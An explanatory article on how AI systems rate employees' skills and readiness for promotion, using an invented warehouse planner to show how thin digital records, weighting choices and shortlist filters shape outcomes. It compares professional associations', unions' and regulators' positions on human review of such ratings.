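# Human supervision of AI ratings in employee evaluation, promotion and development

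## How AI systems rate employees and where the ratings are used

An AI rating is a score, level or label that an AI system gives an employee for a skill, for performance or for readiness for promotion. Some employers use these ratings only to suggest courses, while others show them to the managers who decide on promotion and pay. *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that more companies are exploring AI software for performance reviews. Under human supervision, a reviewer, usually the employee's manager or an HR specialist, checks the rating before it takes effect. If the reviewer changes or rejects the rating, that decision is called an override. A reviewer's influence depends on what went into the rating and what it has already affected by the time the reviewer sees it.

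### Skills inference, step by step

Skills inference is the estimation of a person's skills from records such as job history, training, project work and documents, without a direct test.

AI products that rate employees differ a good deal in the records they use. Microsoft's People Skills service draws on job titles, emails, chats, documents and meetings. It typically refreshes its results every 30 days and ignores activity more than 90 days old. Workday, a supplier of HR software, suggests skills to an employee from her current job profile first, then from completed projects, earlier job profiles and past team roles, and finally from machine-learning inference. The same person can therefore look quite different in the two products.

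The software then matches what it finds to a fixed list of skills, so that "ran the rollout" and "project delivery" can count as the same skill. ESCO, the European skills classification, contains 13,890 skill concepts at its most detailed level, each with a label and a description, according to *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026). Workday offers about 60,000 skills. Microsoft's software infers only skills that are in the employer's own library, so a skill missing from the library cannot appear in anyone's profile.

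Most automated systems name skills without rating their level, as Disansa, Samarasinghe and Gunawardena (2026) point out in *From Lexical Baselines to Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tested several ways of adding a level, using a framework for digital work that sorts 147 skills into seven levels of responsibility. One method turned each text into a list of numbers, found the skill descriptions with the closest numbers, and assigned the level attached to those descriptions. For the skills it identified correctly, its ratings differed from the experts' by 1.6 levels on average. A language model that looked up the descriptions and then had to choose a level was off by 0.68 levels on average and matched the experts' level about half the time. The test material was 30 one-sentence summaries of job roles, so the figures show how hard the task is but do not transfer directly to employees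 with years of records.

The same experiment also illustrates reliability, the degree to which a rating stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. The language-model method missed by 0.68 levels, but an earlier run with identical settings had missed by 0.95.

Other systems estimate skill levels from what people write about each other. In the research system *StaffPro* (2025), a language model extracts observations from peer feedback and performance reviews. Each observation consists of a worker, an observer, a skill and an estimated level. The system then computes a weighted average, L = Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the level in one observation and wᵢ is its weight, which depends on the observation's age.

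Some commercial HR software combines ratings with a simple weighted average. Workday lets the employer assign percentages, which must add up to 100, to feedback ratings, the employee's self-assessment, a skill assessment and a level calculated by an outside system. The weighted average is the employee's skill level. One choice of weights by someone in HR therefore shapes every rating in the company, long before a reviewer looks at any single case.

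Some systems also attach a measure of confidence. Oracle's *Components of Skills Center* describes a points system in which each piece of evidence for a skill level carries a credibility score, and the system marks the level as validated at 100 points. When Workday has no source for a skill, it shows the level as not applicable. This is a sensible way to separate "no evidence" from "low skill", but on this description a single thin source is enough to produce a number that looks like any other.

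Finally, employees can correct the result. According to Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills*, users can confirm or reject each suggested skill, add others, or opt out of the inference, and the system does not suggest a rejected skill again. Microsoft also uses the rates of confirmation and rejection to measure the quality of the suggestions. This is a weak measure, since accepting a flattering error counts the same as accepting a correct inference. In Oracle's product, employees can change their own level only until the system validates it.

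### An employee whose work leaves few records

Ruth, an invented employee, runs warehouse refits for a retailer. She plans on a whiteboard, settles problems by phone and spends most of the week on site. Her refits finish on time, but her mailbox and shared folders contain little record of them. Microsoft says in its documentation that inference may work less well for people who, like Ruth, spend little time in its software, such as frontline and field workers, and for soft skills.

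Suppose an employer's inference engine rates an employee's project management 1 out of 5 based on a handful of documents. She rates herself 4, and her colleagues' feedback averages 3. The employer weights the engine at 60% and the other two sources at 20% each, so her level is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.0. If the employer had instead weighted colleagues' feedback at 60% and the engine and her self-rating at 20% each, the same ratings would have given her a level of 2.8.

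Ruth's rating of 2 may be perfectly reliable, because the engine will find the same few documents next month. Validity is how far a rating measures what it claims to measure, and researchers often show it by correlating ratings with later job performance. The validity of Ruth's rating is doubtful, because it mostly measures how much of her work passes through the company's software.

### Tests, activity counts and chatbots

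Sales material and company policies often use the same name for three other kinds of AI rating, which fail in different ways. In *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Berg and Johnston (2025) propose judging any such tool by its objective, data and programming. These criteria help distinguish the kinds of rating. Berg and Johnston find that systems across HR often have badly chosen objectives and poor data.

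In a scored test or simulation, the data come from tasks the employer sets to assess people. Workera, which sells both tests and inference, says its supervised test measures what people can do and its inference from work records measures what they actually do. The test adapts its questions to the person, while the inference applies fixed rules to workplace documents roughly every four hours during the working day. Workera gives the test more weight and treats agreement between the two as a reason for confidence. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but others also prefer tests. Mercer's *Measuring skills in the age of agile work* reports that assessment professionals doubt whether inferred skills should inform pay, succession or special assignments at all. A simulation in which Ruth had to replan a delayed refit would provide evidence that her mailbox lacks.

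Tests may also fail to measure what they are meant to. The People Matters article *AI in HR needs human judgement, not just blind automation* gives examples from Berg, including games meant to reveal appetite for risk and an organisation that looked for a "growth mindset" by counting how often job applicants used words like "growth" and "learning" in interviews. The second example comes from hiring, but an employer could make the same mistake with its staff's annual self-reviews.

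Activity measurement records quantities such as keystrokes and time at the screen. Unlike skills inference, it does not use the content of a document as evidence of what its author knows. Berg and Johnston warn against equating screen time with how well a person does a job. Ruth would again score badly because she spends her days in a warehouse.

A manager can paste notes into a general chatbot and get back a finished appraisal, without needing a skills list or a level. JPMorgan Chase allows its managers to do this with an internal chatbot, but its guidelines forbid using the tool to assign performance scores or decide promotions, Bloomberg Government reported. Drafting and grading are harder to separate than that rule suggests, because a draft that describes an employee as "still developing as a planner" contains a rating even without a number. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and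 Technology, a US advocacy group, told Bloomberg Government that such tools cannot tell fair criticism from unfair, or relevant from irrelevant, a judgment that managers hand over when they have the tool write the appraisal.

### From the number to a course, a vacancy, a promotion and a pay review

Ruth's rating of 2 can also affect which courses and jobs she is shown. Oracle shows employees learning items that match their current skills and levels, and if nothing matches, the list is empty. A system like this would show Ruth introductory courses in a subject she has practised for years. Oracle also lists vacancies and short internal projects, called "gigs", based on the employee's current skills. Ruth may never see a large refit programme that asks for strong project management, and she would have no particular reason to suspect that it exists.

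Promotion can depend more openly on the rating. Workday's *Reference* guide to skills terminology gives the example of an assistant manager's post that requires level 3 in leadership. A year later, the employee has reached level 4, which makes her eligible for promotion to manager. If Ruth's employer sets similar requirements for project management, she would not qualify for either post with her rating of 2.

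The clearest documented case of AI ratings being used in pay decisions is an old one, reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Your raise is now based on next year's performance* (2018). IBM used its Watson software to infer employees' skills from their experience and projects, and managers considered the resulting rating when deciding on bonuses, pay and promotions. IBM claimed that Watson was 96% accurate, based on a comparison with the company's own analysis with HR experts. The figure therefore measures agreement with those experts and doesn't show whether Watson or the experts predicted employees' later work. Fortune (2019) described a related IBM program that predicted which employees were likely to quit and recommended remedies to their managers, such as more training or an overdue promotion.

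Ruth's missed course also feeds back into her rating. Under Oracle's scheme a completed course is worth 50 points towards a skill level and a completed gig another 50, so that one of each reaches the threshold of 100. An employee who sees neither must find the points elsewhere:

| Evidence for a skill level | Points |
|---|---|
| Endorsement by a manager | 100 |
| Endorsement by a validated expert | 75 |
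| Completed course | 50 |
| Completed gig | 50 |
| Endorsement by a peer with the same manager | 25 |
| Endorsement by any other colleague | 10 |

Ruth's manager could fix this with a single endorsement, if the manager notices the problem. Otherwise her level stays where it is. Oracle's rules do not take away a validated level, but a system that favours recent evidence can. A system with a 90-day window stops counting her one well-documented refit after three months. If she has had no new assignment to replace it, her next rating falls.

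Employers cannot safely assume that AI ratings are harmless when used for employee development. One unsuitable course suggestion does little harm and is easy to reverse. But a few years of such suggestions leave two employees of equal ability with different records, and the promotion panel sees a real difference in experience that the first rating helped to create.

### Four degrees of influence

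An article in Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication, sorts the influence of AI on a decision into four degrees. Its author presents them as a management framework and not as a validated instrument, but they are useful for asking what a rating actually does. Applied to Ruth, they look like this:

| Degree | What the AI does | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Helps a person do the work | Summarises her colleagues' feedback for her manager |
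| Inform | Supplies analysis that a person weighs | Shows her level of 2 next to her project results |
| Recommend | Proposes an action or a ranking | Places her 31st of 40 candidates for promotion |
| Determine | Takes effect unless someone steps in | Removes everyone below level 3 from the list |

How much an AI rating influences an outcome depends on the decision, not the tool. The same skill level can inform a conversation about training and determine who reaches a shortlist.

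Chief Talent Officer illustrates the early filter with an example from hiring. A vacancy draws 600 applicants, and a screening tool rejects 450 of them before the hiring manager sees any applications. The manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes an offer, so a person chooses who gets the job but plays no part in rejecting three quarters of the applicants.

The same arithmetic applies inside a company. An employee's chance of promotion is her chance of getting onto the shortlist multiplied by the chance that the panel then picks her. If the filter keeps her off the shortlist, she has no chance of promotion, however fair, expert or well-meaning the panel is. The panel cannot discover the mistake either, because it never sees her name. Whether the law would regard the outcome as a human decision is a separate question.

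A filter can also cause adverse impact, a markedly lower rate of favourable outcomes for one protected group than for another. If most of the company's field staff are men over 50, or if employees back from parental leave have thin recent records, a cut-off at level 3 will remove a larger share of them than of their colleagues, without anyone intending it. The employer can detect this only by comparing the people removed with the people kept, and a reviewer who works through the shortlist sees only the people kept.

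Organisations seldom give software this much power in a single decision. Chief Talent Officer describes a typical progression in which a tool first summarises applications and later ranks them. Someone then sets a cut-off because there are too many applications, and eventually the cut-off triggers automatic rejections. Each change is a small adjustment to the settings, and nobody approves the combined result.

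Reviewers' habits can also cause drift, even when the settings have not changed. An advisory rating is one that a person weighs with other evidence and is free to reject. A decisive rating settles the outcome, either because the rules say so or because nobody ever departs from it. Formal approval does not show which kind a rating is, since a manager can sign off on an outcome without examining the case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, turns advisory ratings into decisive ones. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A manager prone to automation bias leaves Ruth at 2, while one prone to algorithm aversion may correct her rating but may also throw out accurate ratings for the rest of the team.

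### Skills inference at Johnson & Johnson

The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson tried from the start to keep its inferred skills out of such decisions. Van der Meulen, Tona and Leidner (2024) wrote a case study of the company for the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, and Eastwood's *How companies can use AI to find and close skills gaps* describes the procedure. The company began in early 2020 with its 4,000 technologists. It chose 41 skills it expected to need in five to ten years, including master data management and robotic process automation. It took evidence from the HR information system, the recruiting database, the learning platform and one project-management platform. A model then estimated each technologist's proficiency in each skill on a scale from 0 to 5.

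The technologists rated themselves on the same scale, and the company treated the scores as usable if the two differed by less than one point. This test would have rightly rejected Ruth's scores of 1 and 4. But agreement doesn't make a score valid, since a modest employee with little work on record will confirm a low score that is wrong.

Johnson & Johnson's leadership said that the results would not enter performance reviews. For workforce planning, the company removed names and used the data in aggregate, and employees could opt out. Van der Meulen said that limiting the process to development helped win employees over and reduced bias in their self-ratings. People who expect a score to affect their pay have a reason to inflate it. Employees and managers could also review and adjust the inferences, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI for mapping employee skills*.

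Use of the company's professional development system rose by 20% after the first round. The University of Gothenburg also reports more internal mobility and fewer voluntary departures from digital jobs. These are associations within one company, and other changes in the same years could partly explain them.

The ban on using skill scores in performance reviews removes the most direct way for a score to affect pay. Scores can still affect pay through courses and vacancies, and the company has since expanded those uses. CDO Magazine describes a later company-wide system that maps available roles to employees' skills and shows each person the gaps. By 2024, according to SHRM's *Case Study*, the company was also bringing skills data into hiring and workforce planning. Christina Norris-Watts, its head of assessment and people practices, said in the case study that her team shared a lot of skills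 data with its HR partners but did not trust the data enough for anyone to base an employment decision on them.

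## Why associations want AI ratings to advise rather than decide

Several associations want closer human supervision of AI ratings when a promotion or a salary depends on them, but hardly any ask for a human decision in every case. Trade associations and employers' federations represent organisations, professional societies represent individual practitioners, and unions represent employees.

### Test publishers and employers

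The Association of Test Publishers (ATP) is the testing industry's international trade association. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ATP (2022) said its members included hundreds of publishers and test sponsors, the owners of test content. In its *Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2022), ATP relies on self-governance and warns testing organisations against AI systems that lack rigorous validation, measure harm only vaguely, or have too little documentation for an outside auditor.

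These principles cover only systems that learn. ATP generally does not count software that applies rules fixed in advance as AI. An example is a program that marks a test with the same key a human marker would use. Under that definition, Workday's weighted average and Oracle's points scheme would fall outside the principles. But an employee kept off a shortlist by a fixed formula is no better off than one kept off by a system that learns.

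ATP has since published a guidance paper, *Human Oversight of AI in Assessment*. Members of its AI subcommittee also explain the guidance in a conference session. In *Humans in the Driver's Seat*, Swygert, Kleeman and Weiner present human oversight as a way to make AI-based assessment accurate, fair and lawful. The practical questions they raise include how to align oversight with risk.

Individual experts disagree about how long people will keep this role. ATP's *Assessment in 2040* (2026) collects signed opinions rather than setting policy. Jill Burstein of Duolingo asks where testing organisations will need human oversight and where they can reduce or remove it. Tim Burnett of the Test Community Network compares assessment with self-driving cars, which are meant to progress from "hands off" to "eyes off" and then "brain off", when people stop making the important expert judgements. He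 wants assessment to stop at "hands off", but doesn't expect clear boundaries between the stages.

The Singapore National Employers Federation wants graded oversight. Its president, Kuah Boon Wee, said that oversight should "match the stakes", with lighter monitoring of routine tasks and closer monitoring of decisions that affect people's livelihoods, according to CNA's *Most firms now use AI in HR processes, with human sign-off required*. Deciding what is routine is difficult. The federation gives résumé screening and skills assessments as examples of routine or high-volume processes in which AI decides without human sign-off. Yet a skills assessment keeps Ruth, the warehouse planner with few digital records, off the promotion list. The assessment looks routine when the software makes it, but it later affects her livelihood.

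### Professional societies

SHRM, a US association of HR professionals, says in *The Human + AI Advantage* (2026) that AI should augment human judgement, not replace it, and lists hiring, pay and performance among the high-stakes choices. It tells employers to maintain meaningful human oversight and to prepare managers for it. It wants lawmakers to adopt a single national framework that concentrates on high-risk uses, relies on voluntary standards and offers safe harbours, which would legally protect employers that can document good-faith efforts. It opposes new private rights of action, which would let individuals sue, so it recommends human judgement as good practice without wanting employees to gain a new right to enforce it in court.

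The Association for Talent Development (ATD) represents people who run training at work. *Don't Rely Solely on AI* (2025), an article in its TD Magazine, describes a survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which one in five managers let AI make final decisions without human oversight. The article reports others' advice, not ATD policy. That advice is to teach managers about bias and AI ethics and to promote "human-in-the-loop" governance, in which a person has a set role in an automated process.

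The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) represents psychologists who study work, many of whom develop and evaluate employment tests. SIOP has more than 10,000 members. In a statement on AI-based assessments, SIOP (2022) set five minimum requirements for their use in hiring and promotion:

- The scores are fair and unbiased.
- The content and scoring clearly relate to the job.
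- The scores accurately predict later job performance or another relevant outcome.
- The scores are consistent, for example when the same person takes the assessment again.
- The developer documents every step and decision so that others can verify and audit it.

SIOP's list of minimum requirements does not include human approval. Because these are only minimums, the omission does not mean that SIOP endorses promotion by software alone. But an assessment that predicts nothing fails the requirements even if a manager approves every score. SIOP is concerned with whether an employer should use the rating at all, which has to be settled before deciding who makes the final decision.

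### The rating may not measure the skill

One argument for keeping AI ratings advisory is that they may not measure what their names suggest. The best-documented example is the "growth mindset" word count mentioned earlier. Berg and Johnston trace it to a 2024 Canadian government hiring pilot at the Treasury Board, and reconstruct the method from the patent documents of the Toronto start-up that supplied it.

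Candidates answered recorded questions that the developers designed to draw out the words on a fixed list. Software transcribed the answers, counted the listed words and could calculate a score for a sentence, an answer or the whole interview. The score was one input to the hiring decision.

This method assumes that people who use these words have a growth mindset, and that people with a growth mindset do the job better. Berg and Johnston doubt that such answers identify good employees. The score was formally advisory, but that didn't affect whether either assumption was true.

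Berg and Johnston also reject the common reply that better data would solve the problem. They discuss a game that is meant to reveal job applicants' appetite for risk and reaction time by having them inflate a digital balloon. A vendor could collect scores from a much more representative group and still not know whether the game predicts anything about their work. They think the main problem in recruitment is turning an aim such as "find the best candidate" into something a program can calculate.

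An employer knows more about its existing staff than about applicants, so it can compare a rating with work it has already seen. But the software misses work that leaves no digital trace, such as Ruth's whiteboard planning. Berg and Johnston illustrate how much work it can miss with the example of the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do only what their job descriptions require. Such protests are highly disruptive because so much necessary work isn't in any job description.

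Talent Select AI, a vendor that analyses word choice in job interviews, disputes the criticism of word counts. In SHRM's *Employers fear using AI candidate assessments*, the company's Marc Fogel says a validation study with 66,000 participants supports its method. The number of participants does not show what the words predicted or how well.

In the SIOP white paper *How to Survive the AI Revolution in HR*, Gutierrez and Landers (2024) explain that vendors' claims about AI products for HR are hard to check because vendors publish most of the research on these products, and because a product often no longer exists in the same form by the time independent researchers have tested it and published their results. Gutierrez and Landers advise employers not to trust vendors' claims without further research and to validate a product themselves before adopting it. Both have a professional interest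 in more testing, since Gutierrez is chief science officer of the test company SHL and Landers consults on such systems and audits them.

Doubts about validity are a good reason not to let an untested rating decide anything, but a weaker reason for human review. Ruth's manager can't tell from a level of 2 whether the scale measures project management. Berg and Johnston concede that human interviewers face the same difficulty, because their impressions may not match later success. If nobody has shown that a rating measures the skill, the employer would do better to leave it out than to pass it to a manager as advice, which only adds a misleading number to the manager's own opinion.

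### The manager may know what the software missed

Another argument is that managers know things the software has no data on. Berg and Johnston describe a system for slaughterhouses that used wearable sensors to classify workers' movements as productive or unproductive. Its designers had not programmed it to allow for unexpected problems on the line, so a worker waiting for a repair could look idle. Similarly, data from Microsoft Teams can show that two employees are in constant contact, but not whether they are cooperating or quarrelling, which a manager who works with them usually knows.

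Some of this knowledge can go into the software. Berg and Johnston discuss a large multinational that spent two years developing an AI recruitment system. In the first pilot, the candidates the system rated highly differed from those the managers preferred. The developers then asked managers to write down why they chose or rejected each person and used the answers to retrain the system. It still had shortcomings, and the company settled on a hybrid of human and machine judgement, using a simpler statistical method that it could explain. The managers' knowledge improved the system, but the company still needed their judgement. The argument should be stronger for existing employees than for job candidates, because managers have years of observation to draw on.

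The strength of this argument depends on who reviews the rating. Ruth's own manager knows that her refits finish on time. An HR specialist at head office may have only the same limited records as the software, and would then have nothing to add. The manager also needs to know what the rating already includes. Otherwise, if colleagues' praise for a refit has already raised Ruth's level, her manager might raise it again for the same refit, counting it twice. Berg and Johnston warn that performance systems may not reveal their variables and data, which leaves managers unable to use the results to guide staff.

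### Who answers for a wrong rating

An employee harmed by a wrong rating needs someone who can explain and correct it. *Why human oversight in AI-based assessments matters for bias, trust and accuracy*, from the assessment-software vendor Questionmark, gives this as a reason for human oversight. AI systems bear no legal responsibility for an assessment's outcome, while organisations and their staff remain accountable.

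A company can answer for a rule that it applies automatically without having a manager approve each rating, just as it answers for errors in its payroll software. In the Singapore federation's survey, employers that let AI decide without sign-off nearly always named someone who could reverse the decision. Employees can turn to that person, provided they know a decision has been made.

A reviewer who signs off a rating can take real responsibility for it only if they can see the reasons for it and have the authority to change it. Berg and Johnston point out that vendors protect their data and code as trade secrets, so even the employer may struggle to explain a result. If Ruth's manager signs off her rating, the manager is answering for weights chosen by someone in HR and for code that only the vendor can read.

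Another argument, and the one SHRM develops most fully, is the employer's own legal risk. US employers can face claims over AI tools under existing discrimination law. In *Muldrow v. St. Louis* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee who alleges discriminatory treatment has to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of employment. According to SHRM, courts have since applied the ruling to pay adjustments and performance improvement plans, among other things. Decisions other than hiring, firing and promotion may therefore also carry legal risk.

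SHRM also cites the "cat's paw" doctrine, under which an employer can be liable when a biased person influences an unbiased person's decision. The Supreme Court applied it in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). SHRM argues that a biased AI tool could take the biased person's role. It also acknowledges, more generally, that some legal theories about AI are not yet widely tested.

If SHRM is right, a manager's approval does little to reduce the employer's legal risk, because even a fair manager can pass on the tool's bias by approving its rating without checking it. SHRM concludes that employers must monitor, validate and audit what both people and software contribute to the decision.

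### Whether employees prefer a human decision

Associations also hope that employees will accept a decision more readily if a person makes it. SHRM, for instance, links human accountability in workplace decisions with workers' trust.

Berg and Johnston report a case from the British telecommunications company BT that complicates this. BT's managers used to assign jobs to its field technicians. The company replaced this with software, built in-house with the technicians' help, that recommends jobs for each qualified technician to choose from. Productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third.

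BT changed several things at once, and scheduling differs from rating people, so we can't tell from the figures how employees would react to an AI appraisal. But the technicians did well under a system that took decisions away from managers, perhaps because it gave some of those decisions to the technicians. Johnson & Johnson likewise let employees adjust their inferred skills. Employees may value having some control over the result, whether or not a manager approves it.

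Acceptance is also a poor test of whether a decision is right. An employee may accept a biased manager's verdict, or a sign-off that she wrongly believes followed a careful review of her case.

### What the associations' members gain

Vendors benefit from the view that AI ratings only advise. If a customer's manager makes the final decision, the vendor can describe its rating as one piece of evidence and blame the manager for the outcome. Vendors also help to write the guidance. Proctorio's *What assessment organizations can learn from ATP AI governance report* names experts from ETS, PSI, Learnosity, MHS and Proctorio itself as contributors to another ATP document on AI policy. These organisations make tests or supply the software and services around them. They know the subject well, but would also have to follow any strict rules. In ATP's favour, it calls for documentation that outsiders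 can audit, which creates work for its own members.

Employers benefit from voluntary rules, as a dispute in California showed. Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required employers to keep an inventory of the automated systems they used in employment decisions and to tell workers and applicants when they used them. It would also have given workers access to the data behind decisions on discipline, termination or deactivation. SHRM urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its definitions were too broad and that it would burden smaller businesses and increase litigation without clear benefits to workers. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, citing overreach, unclear definitions and limited evidence of widespread misuse. A company that follows SHRM's advice may well offer Ruth a human review of her rating, but she has no right to insist on one.

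Other bodies also tend to recommend work that their members do. Psychologists validate tests, trainers teach managers about bias, and HR professionals preserve their own role by insisting on human judgement. The Singapore federation matches employers with consultants who help bring AI into HR. These interests are a reason to test the bodies' arguments, but they don't justify dismissing them.

### The unions' reply and the case against discretion

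Trade unions object that an advisory rating still leaves the decision with the employer, because the manager who reviews it works for the employer. Unless employees have a right to see and appeal the rating, or their union has a right to bargain over the system, they depend on the manager's goodwill. Ruth's manager can override her rating of 2 but has no duty to look at it, and Ruth may not know it exists.

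An appeal would let the employee, who has the strongest reason to check the rating, challenge it. Bargaining could change choices that affect everyone, such as the weights used to set skill levels, which a review of a single case cannot change. As SHRM describes the California bill, its right to see data would have covered discipline, termination and deactivation, so it might not have helped an employee who missed a promotion.

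Some researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, share part of this view. Berg and Johnston, who do not write on the ILO's behalf, want workers to take part in the design, implementation and oversight of systems that schedule or evaluate them. In another ILO working paper, Cappelli and Rogovsky describe employee representation and involvement as possible sources of productivity growth. SHRM also favours engagement between employers and workers, as long as it is voluntary. The unions therefore disagree with SHRM mainly about enforcement, because an employer that consults voluntarily can also ignore what it hears. Unions also have their own interest in bargaining rights, which would give them a formal role. An appeal helps only employees who know about the rating and are willing to complain.

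The opposite objection is that human discretion brings in favouritism and error. Berg and Johnston, who are critical of AI in HR, recall that management scholars promoted data-based methods partly to replace personal experience and managerial whim. They also explain that centralised pay rules aim for equal pay regardless of who the employee is, and fear that individually calculated pay would undermine this. The same concern applies to overrides, because each is an individual exception and managers may grant exceptions most readily to people they know and like. Suppose Ruth's manager corrects her level, while a planner at another site with equally thin records has a manager who never checks. Ruth moves up the promotion ranking and the other planner may move down, although his work has not changed. SHRM lists detecting possible bias in managers' evaluations among the uses of AI.

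Human review improves ratings only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If 20 of 100 ratings are wrong, and a manager corrects 8 of them but also changes 10 that were right, 22 ratings are wrong after the review. An employer that keeps no record of its overrides cannot tell whether this is happening. Some employers in Singapore already track the reasons for human intervention, which would also help them see whether some employees receive corrections more often than others.

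## How joint review by people and algorithms is meant to work

People who are allowed to change an AI rating may never look at it. Hybrid review is a procedure that bases a decision on both an algorithm's rating and a person's judgement, and sets the order in which they are considered and the powers each has. Regulators, researchers and an industry working group have described such procedures in detail since 2025. Most of their guidance covers automated decisions in general, with little on promotion, and it is based more on expert judgement than on tests of the procedures.

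### Setting the permitted use

An employer starts by writing down how far the rating may influence each decision. Chief Talent Officer, which sets out the four degrees of influence from "assist" to "determine", suggests a table in which each row lists a decision, the maximum degree allowed and a named owner who can defend it. The employer might then let a skill level recommend courses but only inform a promotion.

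The article also lists questions for vendors. Does the system rank people or reject them by default? Can the employer set a separate limit for each decision? Does the system log every change? Can reviewers search the people it has screened out? The last question matters most to Ruth, the warehouse planner, because her rating of 2 out of 5 could hide her from the panel.

The most detailed guidance for employers comes from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data protection and AI governance. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, August 2026) updates the FPF's 2023 practices and was written with a working group that included experts from Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday. All four sell software for recruiting or managing staff, so they know how employers configure it but would also bear the cost of stricter rules. The practices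 are voluntary, and the document names no union or employees' group among its contributors.

Gray and Rice match the amount of supervision to the risk of a particular use, which they judge by four factors:

| Risk factor | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and sensitivity of data and inferences | Suggests better grammar to an employee | Infers stress from the employee's writing and alerts supervisors |
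| Autonomy and discretion | Applies a fixed rule, such as whether someone has a driving licence | Judges whether someone is likely to be a good driver |
| Proximity to the decision | Answers questions about holiday rules | Approves requests for time off by itself |
| Significance of the impact | Uses past reviews to suggest training to employees | Uses past reviews to suggest to supervisors whom to dismiss |

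They name the assessment of promotion readiness as a use that needs much more oversight than drafting a job description.

Employers can combine the factors into a weighted score, let the riskiest factor set the overall level, or escalate whenever any factor passes a threshold. Suppose HR rates the risk of its course suggestions from 1 (low) to 5 (high), giving 4 for data, because field staff leave few records, 2 for autonomy, and 1 each for proximity and significance. The average is 2, which suggests low risk. If HR uses the highest score instead, the overall risk is 4 and someone checks the suggestions. That rule is safer for Ruth, since the courses she misses now will count against her later.

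Gray and Rice then describe five levels of authority that an employer can give an AI system:

| Authority level | What the AI may do | FPF's example |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous authority | Only what a person, who controls the whole process, allows | Dismissal |
| AI advises, humans decide | Produce scores or recommendations, while a person decides and carries out the decision | Ranking job candidates |
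| AI acts with human approval | Prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it | Processing payroll |
| AI acts with human review | Take a limited action that a person reviews afterwards | Changing schedules, approving time off |
| AI acts autonomously | Act within set limits, under continuous monitoring | Sending alerts, generating reports |

These are examples of what an employer might choose, not firm boundaries. For instance, the first table lists automatic approval of time off as higher-risk, but the second lists it as needing only later review.

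The examples don't include promotion, but the closest one, ranking job candidates, would put promotion ratings at the level where AI advises and humans decide. In practice, the process can move to the next level, where AI acts with human approval. This happens if the software prepares a shortlist and a manager only clicks "approve", even if the policy describes the AI's role as advisory.

Gray and Rice also tell employers to review the system as a whole, in case a part with more authority bypasses a limit set elsewhere. For example, a seemingly harmless weekly report is a shortlist if it lists only employees at level 3 or above.

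### Specifying the task and testing the model

A policy that says "the manager reviews the rating" leaves out most of what the manager needs to know. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list what an organisation should specify. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, separates the work that the AI system supports from the work of overseeing it:

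| Part | For the work itself | For the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals, risks and measurable results | Purpose, goals, and ways the oversight could fail |
| Technology | Inputs, outputs, autonomy and known failures of the AI system | Dashboards, warnings and logs, and how they fail |
| People | Users' skills, discretion, duties and aims | Overseers' skills, authority, duties and aims |
| Organisation | Reporting lines, rules and procedures | Teams, escalation routes, coordination and resources |

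At Ruth's employer, the entry for known failures should record that the software underrates people whose work leaves few documents. The oversight plan would then need a warning for any rating based on, say, fewer than ten documents, and the name of the person who must act on the warning.

Overseers monitor the ratings, assess the risk, decide whether to act and intervene if needed, for example by correcting a rating or stopping the system. Gaube and colleagues apply this loop at three levels. A manager checks individual ratings as they arrive, a technical specialist watches for patterns across many ratings, and a compliance officer looks for breaches of law or contract. Ruth's manager can correct her rating, but only someone who sees everyone's ratings can notice that field staff as a group score too low.

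Members of the team tried the framework on examples from four fields. One was a hiring system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Writing down the roles showed that the system had two designated overseers and that some responsibilities could end up with neither of them. The exercise did not measure whether overseers who use the framework catch more errors.

The employer should test the ratings before anyone relies on them. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) recommends a written plan that states the sample, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. Setting these in advance makes it harder for the employer to explain away a poor result.

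Gray and Rice list several tests. In shadow testing, people rate the same employees without the software, and the employer compares their ratings with the software's. In counterfactual testing, the tester alters a detail linked to a protected characteristic, such as a gap for parental leave, and checks whether the rating changes. Testers also need to run systems built on language models repeatedly, because the same record can produce different ratings.

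Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns in *How Employers Can Manage Risk When Using AI for Employee Performance Management* against treating past promotions as the truth. If earlier panels overlooked field staff, a model that also overlooks them will appear accurate when compared with their decisions. Managers' ratings in a shadow test can be wrong too. Where they differ from the software's, as they would for Ruth, the employer needs other evidence, such as a work simulation, to find out which rating is more accurate.

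A software update can make an earlier assessment of the oversight procedure out of date, because reviewers may have trained on a system that now works differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, therefore includes reassessing the procedure after every update.

### What reviewers need

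The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems overly optimistic. Whether human review is a real check on a rating depends on who does the review and under what conditions.

Ruth's manager knows her work better than an HR specialist would, but he is not neutral. He may like her, or he may not want to lose his best planner to another department. When deciding on a promotion, the employer could ask the manager for evidence and have someone with less at stake weigh it.

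Reviewers need evidence that did not come from the software, because with only the dashboard they can check little more than the arithmetic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. In Ruth's case, these include the completion dates and costs of her refits.

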